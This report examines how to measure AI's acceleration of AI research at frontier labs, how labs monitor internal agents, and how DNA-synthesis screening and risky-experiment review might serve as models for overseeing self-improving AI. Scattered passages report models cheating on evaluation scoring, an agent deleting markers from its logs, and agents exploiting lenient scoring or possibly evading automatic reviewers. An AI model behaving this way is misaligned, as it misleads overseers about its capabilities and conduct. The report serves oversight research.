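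None of the three ways to score a cheating attempt is clearly right. Counting it as a failure could understate the model's ability, since the model might have been able to do the task honestly, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. A reviewer of self-improving systems would want to know about the cheating in any case, because a research agent that exploits its own scoring can report improvements that never happened.

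METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and fell short of the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion is reasonable, but METR would have struggled to reach it from its own test.

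### The share of work done by AI

Tests on a model cannot show how much a laboratory uses it. Only the laboratory has records of that use, and Toner and colleagues found that public evidence on automated research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. All the figures in this part come from the laboratories themselves.

The simplest measure is the share of a developer's code that its AI writes. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. This figure covers lines that went into production and that the company could attribute to Claude. Anthropic's leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. Both figures can be accurate, but a reviewer comparing two laboratories would need to know which code each had counted. The amount of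 code is also a poor guide to its value. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company calls that "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how the company built it:

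1. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July 2026.
2. It grouped them into 542 categories at different levels of detail, 378 of them at the most specific level.
3. Claude investigated how people carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed.
4. A separate Claude graded the degree of automation.

The grades come from a scale by the research organisation Epoch AI. It runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of the work under close human direction, as Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

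By this measure, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an AI system at AL5 would identify a problem, develop and test a solution, and deploy it with nobody involved.

The rise from 1% to 26% may exaggerate how much Claude improved. Work counts towards the 26% only if it reaches AL4, so if much of it was just short of AL4 in February, a modest improvement could have raised the percentage a lot. The Claude grader may also share the blind spots of the Claude whose work it grades. A reviewer could check for this by having people grade a random sample of the same tasks.

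OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses a milestone instead of a percentage. It announced that "according to our measurements" the company had an automated research intern, defined as a system that people direct and that handles clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't include a success rate or specify how much help the intern may have. Even on much shorter tasks, in the four-to-eight-hour range, more than half of the successes over the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention.

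OpenAI also reports that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. The measure counts running time, so an agent that runs for eight hours without making progress still adds a full day. The number of experiments per active researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown. High-level planning still made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote.

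### Why a share is not a speed-up

The acceleration factor is how many times faster AI progresses than it would without help from AI. It is easy to confuse with companies' figures on the share of work done by AI.

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI makes 80% of the work ten times faster. Those 80 days shrink to 8 and the other 20 stay the same, so the project takes 28 days. It runs 1/(0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6, times faster. By Amdahl's law, if AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, the whole project runs 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster.

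If AI instantly did 26% of the work on a 100-day project, the rest would still take 74 days. Automating that part could therefore make the project at most 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast.

Both calculations assume that a share of the work is an equal share of the time, and that the steps happen one after another. But a share of tasks may differ from the share of time they take. The tasks that Claude leads at Anthropic might once have taken 10% of the researchers' time, or 50%. The 1.35 limit applies only to the gain from work that AI leads. AI can also speed up work that it assists with, and if it made 90% of a project twice as fast, the whole project would go about 1.8 times as fast.

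The parts of the work that remain slow limit the overall speed-up. Anthropic has found that people now struggle to review code as fast as Claude writes it, and OpenAI expects computing power to become a tighter limit as other bottlenecks ease. Chan and colleagues describe an extreme case in which AI does almost everything except one human activity, such as setting the direction of research. Automating that last activity would hardly change AI's share of the work, but could greatly increase the speed. In the formula, if AI works ten times as fast as people, raising its share from 0 to 5% increases the overall speed from 1 to about 1.05 times the human speed, while raising it from 95% to 100% increases the overall speed from about 6.9 to 10 times.

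The formula also assumes that the laboratory does the same work as before. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes to reduce one class of errors. The engineer in charge thought this would have taken a person four years. Anthropic probably wouldn't have made the fixes without Claude, so although they were useful, they didn't bring the next model four years closer.

### Estimating the acceleration factor

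A developer can estimate how much AI increases its staff's productivity by asking them. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people in its research teams, and the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. In a review of the company's February risk report, METR (2026) concluded that an earlier staff survey gave little evidence about the level of risk. Its criticisms included the sample size, the framing, and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions.

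The other approach is to combine many benchmark scores into a single index of capability and check whether it is rising faster than before. The two methods can give very different results. When METR examined Anthropic's internal data in the autumn, staff using the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, while the company's capability index was rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Part of the gap is probably due to staff exaggerating their gains. But both figures could be fairly accurate, because someone who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for a training run.

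The index is the better evidence of the two, but it has weaknesses. It covers tasks that are easy to check, and AI may improve fastest on those. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make current progress look fast by comparison. The result also depends on which models are included. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and that METR's figure was higher because it included unreleased models. A reviewer who sees only released models could therefore miss part of the acceleration.

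### Measuring human control

Rapid progress is more dangerous if people no longer understand or control how it happens. Chan and colleagues define the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Automation can widen the gap, because AI systems produce more work than people can check and researchers lose touch with the details. It can also narrow the gap, because AI agents leave fuller records than people do.

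Anthropic reported that in August about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked their actions beforehand and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of those reached a person.

A low rate of blocked actions could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses a lot. To tell which, Chan and colleagues suggest instructing a model to sabotage experiments in a sealed copy of the laboratory's systems and counting how often the monitors catch it. They also suggest that companies check samples of finished AI-written work for faults and sort the results by how closely people had reviewed the work. The results would help define review, which H.R. 10180 leaves undefined even though it calls for an estimate of unreviewed work. If work that got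 a "quick look" contained as many faults as work that got none, NIST could stop counting a quick look as review.

An easier step is to list what AI systems may do without a person's approval, such as changing production code or starting a training run. Laboratories already make these decisions when they set access controls. The list would show the rules but not how staff apply them. If an engineer approved every request without reading it, those requests would still count as approved.

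### Why a threshold is hard to apply

Developers' safety policies set thresholds at which a measurement becomes a reason to act. Anthropic's threshold is the point where AI could compress "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year", which is in effect a sustained doubling of the pace of progress, caused by AI. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level when its impact equals giving every researcher a highly capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. Google DeepMind's policy refers to models that could significantly accelerate AI development. Only Anthropic's threshold is numerical, which should make it the easiest to apply.

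Even so, METR's findings do not establish whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. METR's estimate of 1.9 has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, a figure that is also very uncertain. If AI caused 80% of the extra speed, AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is below the threshold, but the same calculation for the top of the interval gives about 2.4, which is above it. METR also measured against 2024 and 2025, when researchers already had some help from AI, whereas the policy refers to progress from 2018 to 2024.

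People with good access to the evidence have responded to it differently. METR's Ajeya Cotra, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He promised a report on where the company stands against its policy.

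A threshold on the time horizon would have a similar problem. If a policy required extra safeguards for any model with a horizon above 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have been exempt under METR's standard scoring but covered under either alternative.

Timing is another difficulty. A laboratory can't confirm that an acceleration has lasted until it has gone on for a while, and by then the faster research has already produced new models. Chan and colleagues warn that many of their metrics have this delay. Waiting for full automation would be even worse, because research could speed up substantially before AI had taken over all of it. METR criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking this possibility.

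A laboratory and its reviewer could prevent some of these disputes by agreeing beforehand on the comparison period, which models to include, how to treat cheating and how to estimate AI's contribution. They could also agree to act when the top of the estimated range crosses the threshold, without waiting for the central estimate. This rule would cause some false alarms, and with a range as wide as METR's it would already have triggered action at Anthropic.

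## How does biosecurity screening work, and what has the voluntary version achieved?

Biologists have two ways of catching dangerous work before anyone carries it out. Companies that make synthetic DNA check what customers order, and committees review risky experiments before the government funds them. DNA companies have screened orders voluntarily for more than 15 years, so their record is a useful precedent for voluntary review in other fields, whether or not the method suits AI.

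### How a company screens a DNA order

A laboratory that needs a piece of DNA can send its sequence, the order of its chemical letters, to a company online. The company builds the molecule from scratch and posts it to the laboratory. This saves researchers months of work, but someone could also try to obtain part of a dangerous virus this way without having access to the virus. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the concern to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis.

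A provider that screens its orders does so in four steps:

1. Software compares the ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. A match to something dangerous makes it a "sequence of concern".
2. The provider checks who the customer is and whether the customer's institution exists and does this kind of work.
3. If the sequence or the customer raises doubts, a specialist looks at the match and asks what the customer wants the DNA for.
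4. The provider ships the order or refuses it, and may report it to the authorities.

The third step takes the most judgement. Dangerous microbes share many genes with harmless relatives, so a match may not indicate danger. Even when the match is real, the order may be legitimate, because vaccine developers need pieces of dangerous viruses. A start-up founded last month is harder to approve than a well-known virology department. Jason Gammack, who heads the DNA maker Ansa Biotechnologies, admits in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that these decisions can be subjective, and asks for standards that an auditor could check.

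The first step has a different weakness, because the database contains only known threats. Gammack warns that AI can help design sequences that keep a dangerous function but no longer resemble anything in the database. He wants future software to predict what a sequence does, as well as compare it with known threats.

### From company practice to federal framework

Private developers wrote the first screening software in the mid-2000s, and gene synthesis companies could choose whether to use it. In 2009 a group of companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose members agree to follow a common protocol for checking sequences and customers. In 2010 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued guidance for providers, which was also voluntary.

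HHS broadened its guidance in 2023 to cover customers and resellers as well as providers, according to *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a page from ASPR, the department's preparedness office. Under the guidance, anyone who passes on a sequence of concern should confirm that the recipient is legitimate and keep a record of the transfer. The guidance also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the customer's laboratory. Manufacturers should check buyers and have each sequence screened before the machine makes it.

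The White House added some pressure in April 2024 with a framework that applied to buyers. According to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, anyone with federal money for life-science research would have to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines from suppliers that followed the framework. A supplier could still decline to screen, but it would lose those customers. The government relied on suppliers to attest that they complied. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework, and the replacement did not appear until November 2026.

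Non-profit groups have tried to make screening cheaper. IBBIS, an organisation in Geneva, offers free screening software called the Common Mechanism, which providers can run on their own computers. A small company can therefore start screening without buying or writing a program.

SecureDNA, another free system, deals with a problem of secrecy. Customers do not want outsiders to see their designs, which may be commercially valuable, and a detailed list of dangerous sequences could itself be useful to someone with bad intentions. SecureDNA lets a provider check one against the other without revealing either:

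1. The provider's computer cuts the order into short pieces and disguises each piece mathematically.
2. It sends the disguised pieces to several servers. Each server holds part of a secret key and uses it to transform the pieces, without being able to read them.
3. The provider's computer removes its own disguise, which leaves a code for each piece.
4. A database compares these codes with codes for dangerous sequences that SecureDNA made with the same key. Two codes match only if the underlying sequences do.

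The provider learns whether the order contains a match, and SecureDNA never sees the order. Both tools reduce the cost of checking sequences, but the provider's staff must still check customers and resolve doubtful matches. No provider has to use either tool.

### Review of risky experiments

Dual-use research has a legitimate purpose but could also help someone cause harm. For example, a study of how bird flu might spread between mammals could help health officials prepare for a pandemic, but it could also create a virus capable of causing one. Reviewers examine the plan for an experiment and can ask for changes before anything dangerous exists.

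ASPR's *History of Research Oversight Policies* traces the American system to a 2012 policy under which federal agencies checked whether the research they funded involved any of seven categories of experiment on 15 agents and toxins. In September 2014, a companion policy gave universities and other institutions part of this review work, on the grounds that they know best what happens in their own laboratories.

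A month later the government paused funding for some gain-of-function studies, which give an organism new or stronger abilities. The pause covered research likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or better at spreading through the air between mammals. During the pause, an advisory board held public meetings and drafted recommendations for overseeing such work.

The White House used the board's advice in its 2017 guidance on "potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight" (P3CO). A department could resume funding once it had set up a suitable review, and HHS did so later that year with its own P3CO framework. In 2024 the government combined its rules for dual-use research and for pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential into one policy. Trump's May 2025 order called for that policy to be replaced too.

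The government's power here comes from funding the research. The 2014 pause withheld federal money without making any experiment illegal. Most university laboratories can't do without federal money for long, but a company that pays for its own research has much less reason to comply.

The replacement appeared on 20 July 2026. Under the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), agencies may not fund "dangerous gain-of-function research" at all. The definition covers work with a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, such as an agent that spreads more easily or resists treatment, where the consequences for society could be serious. Research that only might produce such an outcome can still receive money after a review:

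1. The lead scientist decides whether the proposal could meet the definition and attests to the answer in writing.
2. If it could, the scientist and a committee at the institution make an initial analysis of risks and benefits. The committee needs at least five experts, none with a conflict of interest.
3. If an agency is considering the proposal for funding, the scientist and committee write a full assessment and a plan for altering the experiment so that it stays clear of the prohibited outcomes.
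4. An independent third-party review body examines the assessment and the plan and sends the agency a recommendation, within 90 days where practicable.
5. The agency decides. If it funds the work, the institution's committee checks at least once a year that the scientist is following the plan.

A scientist whose results unexpectedly meet the definition of what is prohibited must stop at once and tell the agency within 24 hours. Review therefore continues in some form after approval, but it depends on the scientist noticing and reporting the change.

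The review body is less independent than its name implies. Federal funding agencies set it up, and government officials sit on it alongside outside experts. But its members are independent of the scientists they review, since the body must publish their names and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest. The policy gave the agencies 90 days, until 18 October 2026, to establish it. The body will only issue recommendations, but it must report on them publicly every year, so an agency would find it awkward to ignore many of them.

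Screening starts with the scientist's own attestation, and a scientist who wants a grant has a reason to answer that the work is harmless. The review body may audit up to a quarter of such answers each year. A scientist who answers falsely can lose current federal funding and be barred from more for up to five years, and the government may also hold the institution responsible. Because compliance affects whether the government pays, a false statement could also lead to a case under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government.

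Institutions that take federal money must also look for potentially dangerous work that someone else is funding and report it to their main federal funder every year, so the policy covers some privately funded research. For institutions with no federal money, the policy only "strongly" encourages equivalent checks and warns that neglecting them may affect future funding. According to a footnote, stopping all such research would take new legislation. Work done purely on a computer, including the design of new organisms, is mostly exempt until someone proposes to make the result in a laboratory.

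The White House's new policy on high-risk life sciences no longer relies on a list of agents, which is easy to apply but omits anything new. A definition based on risk can cover new organisms but leaves more to the reviewer's judgment. According to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), Jay Bhattacharya, the head of the National Institutes of Health, wants researchers, institutions and funders all to be accountable for reporting high-risk work.

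Specialists were less sure how the policy would work. Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, quotes the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, as saying that agencies could apply the policy in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thought its purpose was to discourage infectious-disease research in general. Both reactions are understandable, because the policy's reach depends heavily on what reviewers count as a substantial risk.

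### The record of voluntary screening

DNA screening spread widely without a law requiring it. By a common estimate, members of the IGSC hold about 80% of the market for synthetic genes. These companies agreed on a screening protocol even though they compete with one another and the protocol costs them money. Their experience shows that screening is compatible with a fast-growing business, which was not obvious in 2009.

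The 80% figure can mislead, though, because it measures the members' share of DNA sales. A few large companies can account for most sales while many small ones don't screen. Customers turned away by one provider can try another, so if the remaining 20% of the market sells to anyone, screening by the members mainly stops people who don't try elsewhere. Membership also shows only that a company has promised to screen, and is weak evidence of how well it does so.

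In 2024, researchers at MIT tested 38 providers, and 36 of them shipped the test orders. The result suggests that an 80% market share does not mean an 80% chance of catching a dangerous order.

Screening has probably prevented some misuse, but how much is hard to measure. Refused orders leave little public record, and nobody can count the people who never placed an order because they expected a check. The MIT result comes from a single test, so it can't establish how often screening fails in ordinary business. It should still carry more weight than the deterrent effect, which is a guess.

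*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the funder Sentinel Bio's targets, which give an idea of how far the industry has to go. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of providers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and it wants 90% of providers to identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. Both targets are shares of companies rather than of sales, which is the better measure if someone determined to get a dangerous sequence needs only one supplier with poor screening.

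Another of Monrad and colleagues' targets is for policies and disclosures to leave enough uncertainty that a malicious buyer can't tell which providers might let an order through. This explains why the public record is so thin. The secrecy is sensible security, but it also protects careless companies from embarrassment. If nobody may publish a list of the companies that fail, customers can't avoid them, and a voluntary system loses one of its few means of pressure. A regulator could avoid this problem by testing companies in private, provided it could also penalise the ones that failed.

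Screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means giving up a sale. Gammack calls voluntary screening largely an "honor system", in which a provider that skips the checks may win the order that a careful competitor lost. One careless company can also undo the work of all the others by shipping dangerous DNA that they would have refused to sell, and a voluntary protocol gives them no power to stop it. The advocacy group ARI (2026) quotes Emily Leproust, the chief executive of Twist Bioscience, as saying that the "vast majority" of DNA companies are good actors but that some are not.

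### Why companies asked for a law

In June 2026, Leproust, Gammack and other executives of companies that would have to obey the law asked Congress in a letter to make screening compulsory. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI also signed it, as did Nobel laureates and former national security officials. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that helped to organise the letter, published it as *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

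The DNA companies already pay for screening, and they support a law because it would make their competitors pay for the same checks. Careful companies would then stop losing orders to less careful ones. Gammack also prefers a single federal standard to a different rule in each state, having seen California consider its own bill, AB 1864. The IGSC and leading companies had asked for such rules for years before 2026.

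The companies may be right, but their self-interest could still influence the details of a law. Large providers already have screening staff and software, so an expensive standard would hurt new competitors more. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, lists regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the rules meant to restrain it, among the risks of the current push. Free tools such as the Common Mechanism reduce this risk if the law accepts them.

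AI made the request urgent. The letter's signatories point out that AI systems now outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures in their own specialities. They concede that the evidence on present-day danger is "genuinely mixed", but they worry that AI will gradually remove the need for expert knowledge, which has so far kept most people from making biological weapons. Someone with good instructions would still need materials, and a company can stop them when they order DNA.

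The AI executives also had little to lose by signing, because the duty would fall on another industry. That is a reason not to read too much into their signatures, but the case for screening doesn't depend on them. Scientists had made that case long before chatbots could answer questions about virology, and according to the letter, supporting screening requires no particular view of AI.

The signatories asked for records of orders as well as screening. A provider sees only its own orders, and a sequence may look harmless until an investigator compares it with what the same person bought elsewhere. With records from every provider, investigators could trace a threat that had passed the initial screening. The signatories also expect people to be less likely to misuse DNA if they know investigators could trace it. Voluntary recordkeeping works poorly here because the companies most likely to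 miss a dangerous order are also the least likely to keep good records.

### What the government has made compulsory so far

The White House responded in part on 5 November 2026 with a National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, 15 months after the deadline in Trump's 2025 order. According to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security non-profit, recipients of federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of the sequence, with an approved system. It must also check who its customers are, report suspicious orders to the authorities and keep records for at least eight years.

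The main improvement on the 2024 framework is verification, since a supplier's own word will no longer be enough. NIST, which also houses the government's AI testing centre, will write the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences, and test screening systems and suppliers by trying to get past them. HHS will publish a list of qualifying suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Benchtop machines will have to refuse any job that a verified screening system has not authorised, apart from limited offline use.

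The penalties resemble those for risky experiments. A buyer who breaks the rules can lose federal funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution. The policy takes effect in stages and will be in full force in October 2027.

The policy works only through public funding, so privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from any supplier. A supplier that serves both publicly and privately funded customers may find it simpler to screen everyone, so the policy will probably affect more orders than it formally covers. But a supplier that sells only to private customers has little reason to change, and a person with bad intentions would have good reason to choose that supplier.

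Experts who welcomed the policy found other gaps. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王方, 2026), a Chinese report on coverage in *Science*, the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts that NIST will get enough money for the work it must do in a short time. Kevin Esvelt of MIT notes that the requirement doesn't cover orders shorter than 50 nucleotides. Gronvall points out that the rules for benchtop machines apply to new ones, while many older machines are already in laboratories. Manufacturers may offer to buy back or exchange the older machines, but don't have to.

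Only Congress can extend the requirement to every supplier. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act*, S. 3741, in the U.S. Senate on 29 January 2026. *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026) explains that the bill would direct the Secretary of Commerce to make gene synthesis companies screen their orders and customers. The bill's findings describe screening as a stopgap while the government develops a more complete biosecurity system.

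The House has a related bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197. Neither bill had become law when NTI reviewed them on 12 November. NTI wants Congress to combine them into one that covers resellers and benchtop manufacturers as well as DNA companies, and that requires the Commerce Department to issue binding rules within a year. NTI aims to have it passed early in the next Congress, in 2027. Until a law passes, an American company with no federally funded customers can legally sell synthetic DNA without screening it.

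## Can biosecurity screening be copied for self-improving AI?

A review of self-improving AI could copy much of the procedure used in biosecurity review, but not the database that DNA screening relies on. Biosecurity reviewers sort cases quickly, look more closely at the doubtful ones, and decide before anyone takes the risky step. The database works because biologists know many dangerous sequences, but nobody has a comparable list of dangerous self-modifications. A laboratory under voluntary review can also ignore the reviewer, whereas a DNA company can refuse an order and a funding agency can withhold a grant.

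| Feature | DNA screening | Review of risky experiments | Voluntary review of self-improving AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer examines | A sequence and the customer ordering it | The plan for an experiment | A system, the records of how it changed, and plans for further changes |
| List of dangers | Databases of known pathogens and toxins | Seven harmful outcomes | No shared list; companies set their own thresholds |
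| Who examines it | The company selling the DNA | The scientist, a committee at the institution and an outside body | Government testers, evaluators inside the laboratory or hired auditors |
| Chokepoint | Before the DNA ships | Before the money arrives | Before first internal use, a large training run or public release |
| Power to stop | The seller refuses the order | The agency withholds funding | The laboratory's own promise, if it has made one |

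### Who has made the comparison

Most comparisons of biosecurity with AI oversight are about AI for biology, such as models that design proteins or genomes. The link there is direct, since such a model might help someone make a pathogen. Few authors have made the comparison for AI that improves AI.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* makes this comparison in the most detail. It looks for industries where the government oversees a dangerous product before anyone sells it, and one of its examples is the American registration system for pathogens such as Ebola virus. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, a Google DeepMind paper (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), discusses DNA screening and recursive self-improvement in the same chapter but proposes different safeguards for them. DNA orders would go through automatic screening, while self-improving agents would run in sealed environments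 without internet access or any way to acquire computing power. The paper recommends treating self-improvement research as "a special case".

In the Washington Examiner opinion article *On AI, let's not replicate the gain-of-function failures* (2026), former New York City politician Joe Borelli compares AI development, including automated research, to gain-of-function experiments on viruses. He wants AI accident reports to be compulsory and the June 2026 order to cover systems that companies use only internally. His comparison is loose, and none of these three works tries to adapt DNA screening itself.

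### What is worth borrowing

The quick sort is probably the most useful part. NTI's *Guidance for Assessing Biosecurity and Biosafety Risks*, written for organisations that fund biology, begins with a rapid screening. The funder asks whether a proposal involves any of the following:

- a pathogen that is known to be capable of causing an epidemic or pandemic;
- a change that could make a biological agent much more harmful, for example by helping it spread;
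- an agent whose ability to cause widespread harm is unknown.

If the proposal involves none of these, it goes through only the ordinary safety checks. Otherwise, the funder assesses how much harm could follow, how likely that is, and whether a safer experiment could answer the same question. The researchers must then reduce the remaining risk and plan how to pause work and tell the funder if results prove unexpectedly dangerous. Funders review only proposals already shortlisted on scientific merit, so they don't spend time assessing the risks of work that would be rejected anyway.

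A self-improving system can produce far more changes than people can examine, so its reviewers need a similar sort. They might ask:

1. Does the change affect the tests that decide which changes stay, or the software that monitors the system?
2. Does it give the system new access, for example to the internet, more computing power or the code that trains its successor?
3. Is its effect unknown because nobody can explain how it works?

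In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a better tool for editing files would pass. The first question would flag the agent that deleted the markers from its logs. Software could answer that question for most code changes by checking which files they alter. The third question would send nearly all direct edits to a model's weights for a closer look, so sorting them would save little work.

The first question in NTI's sorting procedure is whether the research takes place entirely on a computer. If it does, funders must rely on other guidelines, because NTI is still developing its own for such research. AI self-improvement takes place entirely on computers, so biosecurity reviewers have the least experience with the kind of work that AI reviewers would face.

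A shared protocol would also help, as it did among competing DNA companies. *What the AI race can learn from a historic pause in scientific research* (Fountain, 2026) describes the Asilomar conference, where biologists worked out how to pause their race on gene editing until they had safety practices. AI companies face a similar problem, since none wants to slow down unless they all do. If every company follows the same protocol, a careful one falls less far behind its rivals. Agreement should be easier among a few frontier AI companies than among dozens of DNA suppliers, but the AI companies have far more money at stake than the biologists at Asilomar did.

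DNA screening also shows how a check can protect secrets. SecureDNA's cryptography compares exact pieces of sequence, so it can't judge how a program will behave. But a laboratory and its reviewer could make a similar arrangement, keeping the model and the tests secret from each other and sharing only the results. *AI Behind Closed Doors* suggests flying in outside experts, under confidentiality agreements, to run their tests in a secure environment from which they can't take any information. The laboratory would also have to agree not to record the tests, because it could use the recordings to train its next model to pass.

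Biosecurity review also comes before the risky activity begins. Under the registration system that *AI Behind Closed Doors* describes, nobody may possess or use certain dangerous pathogens without a certificate from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). Applicants must submit plans for security, biosafety and accidents, and the Attorney General assesses whether the applicants are a security risk. These duties begin long before there is a product to sell. The AI equivalent would begin before a company's staff start using a model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* recommends testing the model before staff use it, and having a written policy on who may use it and for what.

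*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes starting even earlier. Companies would notify the government of large training runs, later submit a risk assessment for each, and perhaps eventually need approval, which some high-risk biological experiments already require. A voluntary scheme could include the notice and the assessment. Companies already plan and check these runs at length, so a review at that stage need not add much delay. This approach would suit automated AI research better than self-modifying agents, which can change without a large training run. Rules triggered by public release do not cover automated research, as *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes, but either starting point would.

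### A laboratory would be submitting its own product

A DNA company that refuses a customer's order loses one sale. An AI laboratory would be submitting a system that it built at great expense and wants to use, so it is more like a scientist who has to declare whether their own experiment is dangerous.

One fix is to separate the people who want the system from those who decide whether to use it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* proposes that an internal team run the tests and a separate board, preferably of outside experts, decide. The company could still disband or overrule the board, as the paper acknowledges, so the fix depends on how firmly the company has bound itself to keep the board and follow its decisions.

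Another option is to find AI's counterpart to the DNA seller, and the closest is a company that rents out computing power. Tomašev and colleagues see computing power as a natural point of control over AI systems that do sensitive research. A cloud company could ask who its customer is and what a very large job is for, much as a DNA provider does. This would work for laboratories that rent their computers, but not for Google, which owns its data centres. It would also miss small projects like Fan and colleagues' weight-editing experiments, which needed little computing power.

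The cloud company would also have less to examine than a DNA supplier, because a DNA order contains the sequence itself, while a customer's use of processors reveals little about what the customer is training. Biology has the further advantage that a dangerous design can't infect anyone until somebody makes the organism, whereas an improved AI system can start work as soon as its new code or weights exist.

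### The system would keep changing

A DNA molecule does not change between the company's screening and its delivery. But Kwon and Casper argue that no single checkpoint can capture the risk of an internal AI system that calls on other AI systems, changes the code they depend on and starts training runs. It may even be hard to say where such a system begins and ends.

A finished model can change after review too. *AI and biosecurity*, a 2024 article in *Science* by Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues, gives the example of Evo, a model trained on genomes. Its developers left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data, then published the weights. Within weeks, other scientists had trained it further on a harmless family of viruses that infect humans, but someone else could have chosen a dangerous one.

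The obvious fix is to review the system repeatedly. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends assessing AI-enabled biology before the research begins and again throughout. Reviewers could also approve a range of changes instead of a single version, which would reduce the number of reviews. American rules on chemicals already work this way. A company that wants to try out a new substance with a few customers must tell the Environmental Protection Agency the maximum amount it will make and the maximum number of people it will expose.

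A reviewer could likewise allow a self-modifying agent to rewrite its tools but not its tests, and to use only a fixed amount of computing power. Anything beyond those limits would need a new review. The developers of a small agent could enforce this in software, as Ganesan's Infinity Machine partly does. In a laboratory where thousands of agents and people work on the same code, the limits would be much harder to define, and many small permitted changes could add up to a large one.

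### Nobody can list the dangers

The American list of regulated pathogens and toxins has only 63 entries, according to *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Export controls bring the total to about 150. CSIS worries that AI will one day design a dangerous organism that isn't on any list. Screening self-improving AI is already harder, because there is no list to start from.

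To make up for gaps in the lists, CSIS proposes sorting DNA orders into risk levels by function. Tomašev and colleagues propose using an independent AI system to predict whether the product could be harmful, but they warn that someone could alter a dangerous sequence until the predictor no longer flagged it. A self-improving agent might get past an automatic reviewer in the same way, even if no person intended it to, since the agents in the Infinity Machine repeatedly found ways to exploit lenient scoring.

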